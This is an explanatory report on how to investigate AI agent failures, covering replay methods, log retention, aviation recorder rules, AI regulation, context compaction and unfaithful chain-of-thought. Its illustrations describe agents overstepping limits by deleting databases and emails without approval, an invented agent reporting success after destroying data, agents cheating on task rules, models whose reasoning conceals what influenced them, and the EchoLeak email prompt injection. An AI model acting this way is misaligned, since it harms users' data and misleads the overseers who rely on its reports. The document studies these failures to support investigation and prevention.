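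### From one call to thirty

Small differences add up over a long run. Suppose that each of the shop agent's model calls has a 98% chance of matching the original, and that it makes one call per step. The chance that all 30 calls up to the deletion match is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

So an investigator would get an exact rerun of those 30 steps only about 55% of the time, and of the whole 50-step run about 36%. For a 95% chance of matching all 30 calls, each call would have to match about 99.8% of the time. These estimates treat the calls as independent, which they may not be if the server is unusually busy throughout the rerun.

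The 98% figure is invented, but it lies between the rates in the two studies above, where about 97.5% of the maths answers and 98.9% of the tool calls stayed the same. Matching every token is harder than matching an answer. When Qi and colleagues changed the other requests in an ordinary batch, the full outputs were identical in only about 53% of comparisons. At that rate, 30 calls would almost never all match.

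The failure may recur even if the rerun isn't exact. The agent could word its reasoning slightly differently at step 8 and still delete the table at step 30. An investigator who insists on matching tokens would count that rerun as unsuccessful, although it reproduced the event the shop cares about.

### Record-and-replay

*Record-and-replay* repeats a run without needing the model to produce the same output again. While the program runs, software saves everything that enters it from outside, such as the model's responses, tool results, clock readings and random numbers. When the program runs again, the software supplies the saved value each time the program requests one of these inputs. For agents, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the model call as one more outside input to record.

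In the shop's case, the harness would start again with the engineer's request. When it called the model, it would receive the logged response, and when it opened the setup note at step 12, it would receive the old text. At step 30 it would receive the delete command and then the database's logged reply, without touching the real database. The investigator could pause the harness at any point and inspect it, and might find, for example, that it dropped a warning at step 20 to save space.

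Replaying the model's recorded outputs through the harness can be exact, even for a commercial model whose weights only the provider has. But only the harness runs again, so the investigator learns nothing new about why the model chose to delete the table or how likely it was to do so.

Several conditions have to hold for the replay to be faithful:

- The recorder must capture every outside input. If a programmer forgets to mark one, the program will make that call live during the replay, and the result may differ without anyone noticing.
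- The rest of the program must behave the same way when it receives the same inputs. This requires the same version of the harness, and it becomes difficult when an agent makes several tool calls at once.
- The replay software must check each new request against the log. The system in Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, compares both the content and the position of each request and stops at the first mismatch.
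- If some of the run is live, the investigator must restore or isolate the outside systems that it touches.
- There must be a rule for requests that are not in the log. As Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out, a list of saved answers is no longer enough once the agent asks a different question.

The last condition matters most for counterfactual reruns. If the investigator corrects the setup note, the agent may well decide to query the table. The log contains no result for that query because the original agent never ran it, so the investigator needs a working copy of the database.

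Tools for exactly rerunning a logged failure exist but are immature. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that current testing frameworks give developers only limited support for replaying the random elements of an agent's run.

### Using a recorded failure to test a repair

An investigator can also replay most of a run while one part executes live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) call this *cut-point replay* and use it to test whether a change to an agent's software would have stopped a past failure.

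Chawla and Koul tried it on six recorded failures. In each, a small agent called a model, then a tool, then the model again, and the tool took an unsafe action. In one case, a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares became an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Another agent deleted a production file. For each failure, they also wrote a repaired tool with a safety check, such as a limit on the value of a trade.

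The test replayed the first model response from the log, so the tool received exactly the same unsafe order. The tool and the second model step then ran live. In all six cases, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the repaired one. A test that took every response from the log failed even with the repaired tool, because it returned the tool's old result and so could not detect the repair.

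To see whether the tests would catch other mistakes, Chawla and Koul generated 192 slightly altered versions of the repaired tools. The cut-point tests flagged 51 of them, and none of the other 141 allowed the recorded unsafe action. In 110 of those, the alteration made no difference for the one input in the recording, and in the other 31 it changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored. A single incident provides only one example of a dangerous order, so a repair that stops that order might still miss a slightly different one.

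Chawla and Koul also replayed the complete recordings 20 times, and every repetition matched. These matches show that the replay software works on short runs. They can't be used to estimate how often a real model would repeat its mistake, because a full replay never calls the model, and the "model" in these agents was, as Chawla and Koul acknowledge, a simple stand-in that always gives the same response. Recording each call took about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes, so speed is not a good reason to leave recording out.

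The shop could use cut-point replay to test a rule requiring an agent to get approval before deleting a table. The investigator would take the delete command from the log, send it to the new harness, and check that the harness blocks it. The test would be useful even if nobody found out why the model issued the command.

### How much of the run has to match?

In the AppWorld study described earlier, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original run in printed text, database changes and verdict. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

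Most of the original mismatches did not change the outcome. In 25 of the 29 runs that did not match, the printed text first differed in the expiry details of login tokens (temporary passes an app issues when someone signs in). When Liu and Lu let the code in these 25 runs continue to the end, 24 produced the same final database and verdict as the original, and one did not finish in time. But this finding applies to fixed code. A live agent reads the text its tools return and might act differently if that text changes.

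In the other four runs, the text and verdict matched but the databases differed, including in their password-reset details and messages. An investigator who checked only what the agent saw would have accepted these replays.

Even matching databases may not be enough for an exact rerun, because a program also has *hidden state*, which is information in memory that neither the printed text nor the database contains. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed all three checks both with and without the resets, which gave them two copies of the apps that looked the same. They had each copy execute the same extra command, which sent a password-reset code. Both copies returned the same response but wrote different data to their databases, because their random-number generators were at different positions. When the researchers aligned the generators, the difference disappeared.

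That difference was harmless, since either reset code would have worked. A second test on the same two copies had a more serious result. One copy had issued the same login token every time, while the other had issued 20 different ones. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out and then tried to reuse the first token. Logging out had cancelled the token in the copy that had only one, so the app rejected the next requests. The other copy accepted them and changed a playlist. The list of cancelled tokens was not in the database, so comparing the databases could not have revealed the difference.

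Something similar could mislead the shop's investigator. Suppose they restore the database to its state just before step 30 and correct the note in the agent's context, and the deletions stop. The correction may have worked, or the agent's login may have expired in the restored copy. Running the agent from the same copy with the note uncorrected, like Canale and Soulis's placebo, would help to tell which, because an expired login would stop the deletions in that run too.

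It is unclear how common such problems are. Liu and Lu found the login difference in a single run, which they examined because it was informative, and the recorded agents used a model from 2024. They also replayed 12 runs from a different set of tests and found no mismatches.

### What "exact" can honestly mean

A model that an operator runs locally can be rerun exactly, producing the same tokens in the same order. Shah found that a local model repeats its outputs exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Xin and colleagues got exact repeats from Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large model, on four GPUs, even when the other requests in the batch changed. The operator needs to keep the same weights, software version, chip type, settings and seed, since a different chip or software version can change the rounding. The operator should also test that the setup repeats its outputs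 before relying on it, as Qi and colleagues' single-request case shows.

A customer of a hosted model cannot meet these conditions, because the provider controls the servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that changes when the company alters its systems, but it says only that outputs will be "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same feature, says that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer responses generally vary more. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. According to a user's post in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company has marked it as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

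Anthropic gives customers even less control over sampling. Its *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, return an error for any non-default temperature, so an investigator cannot set the temperature to zero on them.

Some of Anthropic's rules also affect counterfactual reruns. An agent that uses Claude normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, in what Anthropic calls thinking blocks. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic rejects a request that changes an earlier message and then includes reasoning from a later turn. The shop's investigator therefore could not correct the note at step 12 and keep the agent's reasoning from steps 13 to 29. Leaving out that reasoning should avoid the error, but it would be a second change to the context. If an outside investigator with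 a different account sends thinking blocks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for the shop, Anthropic's system removes the blocks and still answers, so the replay would run without part of the original context and without an error message.

A customer of a hosted model can call the logged response exact, as well as a record-and-replay run that uses it. A new call to the model is another sample, even if it returns the same words. The provider may be able to rerun the failure exactly if it kept the right version and was already running it in a deterministic mode when the failure occurred.

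The word "exact" is hardest to justify for an agent that acts on live systems. Nobody can unsend an email, and a website may have changed since the agent read it. Investigators can replay the recorded part of such a run exactly, up to the point where they let something run live. After that, they are experimenting on a copy, and they should say which parts of it they compared with the original. Product labels are a poor guide to whether a replay is exact. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, lists an "exact" replay mode that only reports whether a run has a fixed software environment and a seed for every call, without rerunning anything.

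## What has to be recorded, and how long is it kept?

US regulations specify what an airliner must record and who must keep the recordings after an accident. No comparable rule covers most AI agents, so the evidence available after a failure depends largely on how the operator set up logging and how soon the provider deletes its copy.

### The aviation benchmark

An airliner carries two recorders. On airliners built since August 2002, the flight data recorder must record at least 88 kinds of data, such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and keep the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder records the crew's conversation, their radio calls and background sounds such as alarms.

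Until recently, cockpit voice recorders had to hold only two hours of sound. The FAA explained when it proposed a longer period that a full recorder overwrites its oldest sound. Two hours is usually enough after a crash, because the recorder loses power and stops, but it is often too short when the aircraft lands safely and its systems stay on. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 in mid-air. The crew landed, but nobody cut power to the recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. The FAA counts more than a dozen accidents and incidents since 2003 in which investigators lost useful audio this way, according to Airways' *U.S. Mandates 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*.

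The new minimum for cockpit voice recordings is 25 hours. Congress required it for airliners in 2024, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends it to newly built aircraft more generally. Airlines have until May 2030 to refit the aircraft they already fly. The FAA estimates that refitting every US aircraft that has a voice recorder would cost about $582 million, or $25,000 each (PolicyRisk, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*).

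Federal rules also require the operator to preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records after an accident until the NTSB takes custody of them. An airline must keep the recorder data for at least 60 days, and longer if the NTSB or the FAA asks.

AI failures are more like the Alaska Airlines case than like a crash. When the invented shop's agent deleted the customer table, nothing lost power, and the agent carried on for another 20 steps and reported success. If a provider deletes logs after a fixed period, that period starts before anyone knows there is something to investigate.

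### What an agent's log would need to contain

Ezell and colleagues propose an equivalent list for AI agents, in three categories. *Activity logs* cover all inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the harness. *System documentation and access* covers how the developer built and changed the system, and the means to run it again. *Tool information* covers what the agent's tools could do, who gave the agent access to them, and what state they were in.

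Ezell and colleagues also match each item to the causes it can reveal. In the shop's case, the main items would be these:

| Item | What it is in the shop's case | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| *Activity logs* | | |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Whether they encouraged the agent to act without asking |
| User's prompt | The engineer's request to clean up the test data | Whether the request was too vague |
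| External information | The setup note, as worded at step 12 | The outdated line about the table |
| Harness logs | What the harness added to the context or dropped from it | A warning that the model never received |
| Reasoning and actions | The chain of thought and the delete command | Whether the agent considered that the data might be real |
| *System documentation and access* | | |
| Change logs | Dates and contents of updates to the model and harness | Whether a recent update made deletion more likely |
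| Configuration and model access | Model version, temperature, seed, and a way to run the model | Little by itself, but a rerun requires it |
| *Tool information* | | |
| Access and permissions | The database password and where the agent got it | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Tool state | The database before, during and after the deletion | What the agent would have found if it had looked at the rows |

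Most tools for logging agents mainly record the first category, but some causes don't appear there. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. Even a complete conversation log could not have revealed this. OpenAI had to know what it had changed, and even then it could offer only a hypothesis.

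Other causes can't be identified without the activity logs. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe the attack but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two cases might need different remedies, and the agent's reasoning text could help to tell them apart.

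Operators are probably more likely to lack the state of the tools than any other item. A transcript contains only the rows the agent asked to see, and the shop's agent deleted the table without looking at its rows. Without a backup from shortly before step 30, the investigator can't resample from that point, because an agent that decided to check the rows would find nothing there.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

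The shop's harness and the model's provider may each hold a copy of what went into and came out of the model. Providers keep theirs mainly to detect abuse, and they delete it quickly:

- OpenAI's default for developers who build on its models is 30 days, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026).
- Anthropic's default was also 30 days when Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025. It kept material that it had detected breaking its usage policies for up to two years.
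- Google's policy for developers using Gemini gave a period of 55 days in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some customers *zero data retention*, a contract under which the provider normally stores no inputs or outputs. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may rule out a full investigation, but suggest that strict rules about who qualifies could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Those rules would not help much with accidents like the shop's, or with most of those Wang and colleagues collected, because they involved no attacker to screen out.

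Keeping records for a month may be enough for a failure as obvious as a missing customer table, but less obvious failures can take longer to notice. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic didn't detect this until late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic was running its own test and could set its own retention period. A customer who relied on the provider's 30-day copy and discovered a failure that late would have found the copy already deleted.

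It is safer for the operator to keep its own log. Darinor, a company that writes about securing AI agents, argues that the harness is the natural place to record it, because the harness handles every context before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs. Darinor also recommends storing the log where the agent can't rewrite it. The shop's agent had a password to the live database, so if the harness had saved its logs there, the agent could have deleted them along with the customer records.

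### What happens when the logs have expired

Microsoft's 2023 email breach is a well-documented example of an investigation that lacked the logs it needed, although it was not an AI incident. A hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained one of the company's signing keys, which let it forge the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. The group read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, published its review in April 2024.

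The State Department discovered the breach because it paid for a premium service that logged each time someone opened a mail item. Many other customers had no way to notice the same activity because Microsoft's cheaper plans did not include those records.

In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had got the key. A system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory that happened to contain the key. Staff had moved this file to a less protected network, and the hackers had reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route, but acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft because, under its retention policies, it had not kept them that long.

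In March 2024 Microsoft corrected the account, saying it had not found a crash file containing the key. According to the Board's review, the company had investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

Older logs might not have settled the question, since nobody knows which system the key was stolen from. But they could have ruled out many of the 46 hypotheses. Without them, a plausible story remained the official explanation for six months.

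The ability to rerun a model could make this mistake easier. Suppose the shop has lost its log and the investigator suspects the setup note. They write a likely version of the context, including the note, and run the agent 100 times. It deletes the table in 25 of those runs. This shows that the note could have caused the deletion. But a context with a vaguer request and no note might produce the same rate, and without the log the investigator can't tell which context the agent had.

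### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs. Article 12 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make those systems automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

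These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent at an online shop would not normally count as high-risk. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events but not of the model's complete context, so a company might comply with a log that is useless for a rerun.

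The duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Another part of the Act protects the system itself as evidence. Standard Intelligence's *Incident Response* says that Article 73(6) bars a provider from altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. The guide advises companies to capture the model's version, configuration and logs before rolling anything back, unless the system is still causing harm. The restriction would matter a great deal for replay, because companies naturally respond to a failing model by changing it.

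Under separate rules in the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also commit to keeping the data they gather on such an incident for at least five years. But that commitment starts once a company has identified an incident, so it doesn't protect logs that expired earlier. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the reporting duty has significant limits too, and that events like the Hugging Face breach may go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act with its purpose in mind.

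The main US laws come from three states and apply to the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an event counts as a safety incident under the New York law only if it provides evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as catastrophic loss of life or major economic damage. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports and adds an annual independent audit. The shop's lost table is far less serious than the harms these laws cover.

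### Reports without evidence

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that all three state laws share a weakness. They require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company could meet these requirements on one page without keeping the transcript, the model version or the state of any tool. Federal rules require an airline to preserve its recorder data after an accident, even if it has sent the NTSB an accurate written account.

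The reporting deadlines make the gap more important. It can take weeks to understand the cause of an AI failure, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. A report due within 72 hours will therefore rarely explain much, and its main value is to tell the authorities that there is something to investigate. They can investigate only if the evidence is kept after the report is filed.

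Companies already have some legal reasons to keep evidence, especially after a well-publicised disaster. US courts can penalise a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, the RAISE Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the documents it requires, and Illinois's auditors might ask for records of past incidents. But the duty to preserve records for a lawsuit generally begins only when the company can foresee the suit, so it does not cover logs that a routine schedule deleted earlier. The laws also leave a bad incentive in place, because a company that deletes early has less to hand over if its safeguards turn out to have been poor.

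Legislators may also never have intended these laws to support investigations. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation because it makes developers disclose how they manage risk and leaves others to judge. On that reading, the problem LaRoche has identified is more a missing law than a drafting error.

Federal guidance goes further but is voluntary. In October 2026, the technical standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. One of the ten practices is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of root causes, and stronger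 controls before a system resumes work. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the three agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

Under the guidance, an operator needs a record of everything the agent read before it can even classify an event. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If someone hid instructions in a web page and the agent obeyed them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the shop kept the delete command but not the text of the setup note, it could not rule out that someone had planted the false line.

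### The case for deletion

There are good reasons not to make everyone keep all their records for years. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal problems. An agent's log can be just as sensitive, because it may contain passwords, private email and customer records that the agent happened to open. A large store of such material attracts thieves, and deleting records prevents a company from leaking them later.

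In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The Times and other publishers had argued that conversations deleted by users might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely, along with most material from developers who used its models. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers and customers with zero-retention contracts.

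OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had no part in the dispute. The complaint was serious because the company had told people that deleting a chat would remove it. The obligation to keep new chats ended in September 2025. Later in the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A user could reasonably conclude that a stored conversation may be used for purposes that neither the user nor the company expected.

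The court order that required OpenAI to keep user conversations for months is a poor model for incident investigation, because it covered an enormous number of harmless conversations to preserve evidence on one question. But OpenAI could comply, which weakens the excuse that keeping data longer is impractical.

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict by restricting how recordings are used. Pilots' unions objected to the 25-hour rule on privacy grounds. Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft* reports that the FAA replied that existing protections limit the use of voice recordings to safety investigations, but acknowledged continuing concerns about how operators handle recordings they get back. Federal law also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public, and courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

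AI logs have no comparable protection. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. If legislators require companies to keep logs longer without limiting how others can use them, companies may record less.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers would keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it if an incident needs investigating. They would keep logs for longer from the start where failures are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Extending the period works only if somebody notices the failure before the logs are deleted, so setting a longer period from the start matters more. An agent with write access to a live database is a good candidate for long retention, because it can do a lot of damage and its logs are less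 likely than a personal chat to contain things someone said in confidence.

Ezell and colleagues also suggest that incident reports could contain redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full version for investigators. Keeping only the redacted version would be a mistake, because redaction changes the context. If the shop replaced every customer's name and address in its stored logs and backups with a placeholder such as "CUSTOMER_1", an investigator who resampled from step 30 would give the agent rows that look like test data, without the real names and addresses that could have stopped it.

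## What does a complete log still leave out?

Even a complete transcript leaves out much of what an investigator may need. It omits the memories, files and search indexes the agent could use, and outsiders often see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Even the full reasoning may be an inaccurate account of what led to an action. The transcript also contains little about the people who set up the agent. Operators can preserve the stored data with better logging, and providers can disclose the full reasoning. But investigators need experiments to check whether the reasoning is accurate, and interviews and company records to find out why people acted as they did.

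Suppose the invented shop saved everything that the model received and wrote, and that nobody altered the log afterwards. (The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to deal with false and missing records.)

### Memories, indexes and files

Many agents can save notes for later sessions, and the harness adds these memories to the context when they seem relevant. Suppose the false claim about the customer table came from a memory that the agent had saved in March. The transcript of the July accident would contain the memory but not its origin. The investigator would also need the March session to learn whether the agent had misread something, an employee had misinformed it, or an attacker had planted the claim.

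The transcript contains the passages that the agent retrieved, but not the rest of the search index. If the agent searches for something else during a counterfactual rerun, today's index may return documents written since the accident, including the staff's messages about the lost table. Files may also have changed, for example if the engineer has corrected the setup note.

Wreckage is easier to preserve than software, because it changes little once investigators have moved it to a secured hangar. A company's software keeps changing after an accident, so the version that was running is lost unless someone saves a copy.

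In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), two editors and 23 experts discuss what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They recommend recording where any retrieved data came from and the version of each memory and data source, or a full copy of any that has no version number or that the agent can write to. They warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices that an agent's memory has been corrupted, because an attacker can do this gradually.

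It is unclear how often missing state spoils a replay, but the AppWorld tests suggest that some runs are much more vulnerable than others. When Liu and Lu replayed the 71 failed runs under the reconstructed settings, all 41 runs with at most one login matched the originals on every check, but only one of the 30 runs with several logins did. The runs that used several apps all had repeated logins too, so these results do not show which feature caused the mismatches.

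### When the harness replaces the context with a summary

A long run eventually fills the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The harness then usually prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

If a log shows the whole conversation but not the exact context of each model call, an investigator may find an instruction near the top and conclude that the model ignored it, when compaction had already removed it from the model's context. Similarly, the tower's radio transmissions before the Washington collision included words that the helicopter crew never heard.

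In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explained that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

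After the deletion, the agent told Yue it had saved a rule to its memory requiring her approval before it acted. If it did save the rule, a rerun with the current memory might delete nothing, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the original deletion was a fluke.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's explanation on a similar task with a different model. Across 100 sessions, their agent deleted no emails before compaction, but in 30 it deleted some without approval afterwards. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the instruction survived. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation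 but not all of it. In one session the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

*Governance Decay* (2026) isolates the effect of a lost rule more clearly. GLM, one of the models it covers, never broke the rule in a long context without compaction. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it worked from a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when the researchers put the rule back into the same summary. An investigator who has the logged summary could run the same test on a real incident.

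Summaries seem especially likely to lose prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user requirements. The next summary lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. A model can often recover what it is building by reading its own files, but a user's "don't touch the live data" may exist only in the conversation.

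In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two. Some agents cheated, but Salle and colleagues found that the cheating had started before the first summary, so rules lost in compaction could not explain why it began. An investigator who finds a missing rule should check whether it disappeared before or after the agent first broke it.

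An operator can close this gap by logging the exact context sent with every model call, including each summary. This takes more storage, but no new technology or help from the model's provider.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot see

Customers of the leading commercial models may never receive the full chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic began returning summaries to developers with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. Developers who run an open-weight model can log the full chain of thought.

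Suppose the shop's agent reasoned at step 30 that the names in the table looked real but the setup note described them as test data. An investigator who read that reasoning would know that the agent had noticed the danger and trusted the note anyway. A two-line summary might include only that the agent had identified the test table and would now remove it.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving the reasoning tokens, but the shop cannot save text it never receives. The provider would have to keep the original and show it to investigators. Cockpit audio is a workable precedent, since NTSB investigators can listen to it but the agency cannot release it. A similar rule could let investigators read the full reasoning without revealing it to the provider's competitors.

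The internal reasoning that providers withhold may be better evidence than a model's visible output. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites research suggesting that this reasoning can reflect how a model reached an answer more accurately than that output does.

### Reasoning that misstates the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately reflects what led to the model's output. Unfaithful reasoning can be coherent and plausible, so it is hard to detect by reading.

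*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models for unfaithful reasoning, using 4,834 pairs of questions where one correct answer is yes and the other is no, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type.

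Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The test used strict thresholds and could catch only one kind of mismatch, so the low figure does not mean that 99.96% of that model's reasoning was accurate. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could cause some of the inconsistencies without any rationalising.

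Each answer in such a pair can look reasonable alone, and the problem appears only when someone asks the opposite question. An investigator needs to run the model again to ask it, and can't do so with just the transcript.

More recently, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models released up to mid-2026 about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They also told each model about the user's leanings, using identical words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed those leanings, they counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

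All 15 models stated this less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to identify answers that followed the user's leanings. Reading the chain of thought detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the information had been in the user's message.

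The shop's setup note also reached the agent through a tool, so if the reasoning at step 30 does not mention the note, that is weak evidence that the note had no effect. The gap may be a different size in this case, because the models in the experiment were giving opinions on political, ethical and similar questions, not operating a database. The experiment also measured whether the reasoning stated a decision, which does not prove that the information caused the answer.

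A model's reasoning can be uninformative without being false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives no incorrect reason for an action, but nobody could have predicted the action from its reasoning.

Better logging cannot fix any of this, because the log already contains every word. Accident investigators have a similar problem with pilots. The Black Hawk's instructor pilot said that the crew had the jet in sight, and the recorder captured his words but not which lights the crew were looking at. Investigators cannot put the crew back in that situation, but someone investigating an AI incident can test the note's effect with a counterfactual rerun, regardless of the model's stated reasoning.

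### Why people acted as they did

Suppose the harness had required the engineer's approval for the delete command, and the engineer had clicked "approve". The log would contain the click and its time, but not whether the engineer had read the command or had approved so many harmless ones that clicking had become a habit. The Therac-25's operators at Tyler had formed a similar habit, and a log of only their keystrokes would have made it look as if they were deliberately overriding a warning.

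Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both how much autonomy the designers meant an agent to have and how much it had in practice. This record would show, for instance, that an agent meant to be supervised had run all night with no one watching, but the investigator would still have to find out why.

The transcript also cannot show why someone stored the live password where the agent could find it, or why nobody acted on an alert. Emails, work tickets and staffing records can answer only some of these questions. Staffing records could show that the Washington tower had enough controllers that night, but not why the supervisor kept two positions combined. Companies could require employees to write down their reason whenever they grant an agent access or switch off a safeguard. This would help, though people under pressure may write a brief reason that sounds acceptable rather than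 the real one.

Employees are more likely to be candid if they won't lose their jobs over what they say. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation rules, which require people to report but protect them from punishment and require identifying details to be removed.

Without evidence from people, a company can also blame the model for decisions the company made. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses that phrase to describe companies claiming that "the algorithm did it". After Yue's accident, Crawford called for audits that trace the whole process and identify who was responsible.

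### What outsiders could learn about the Replit deletion

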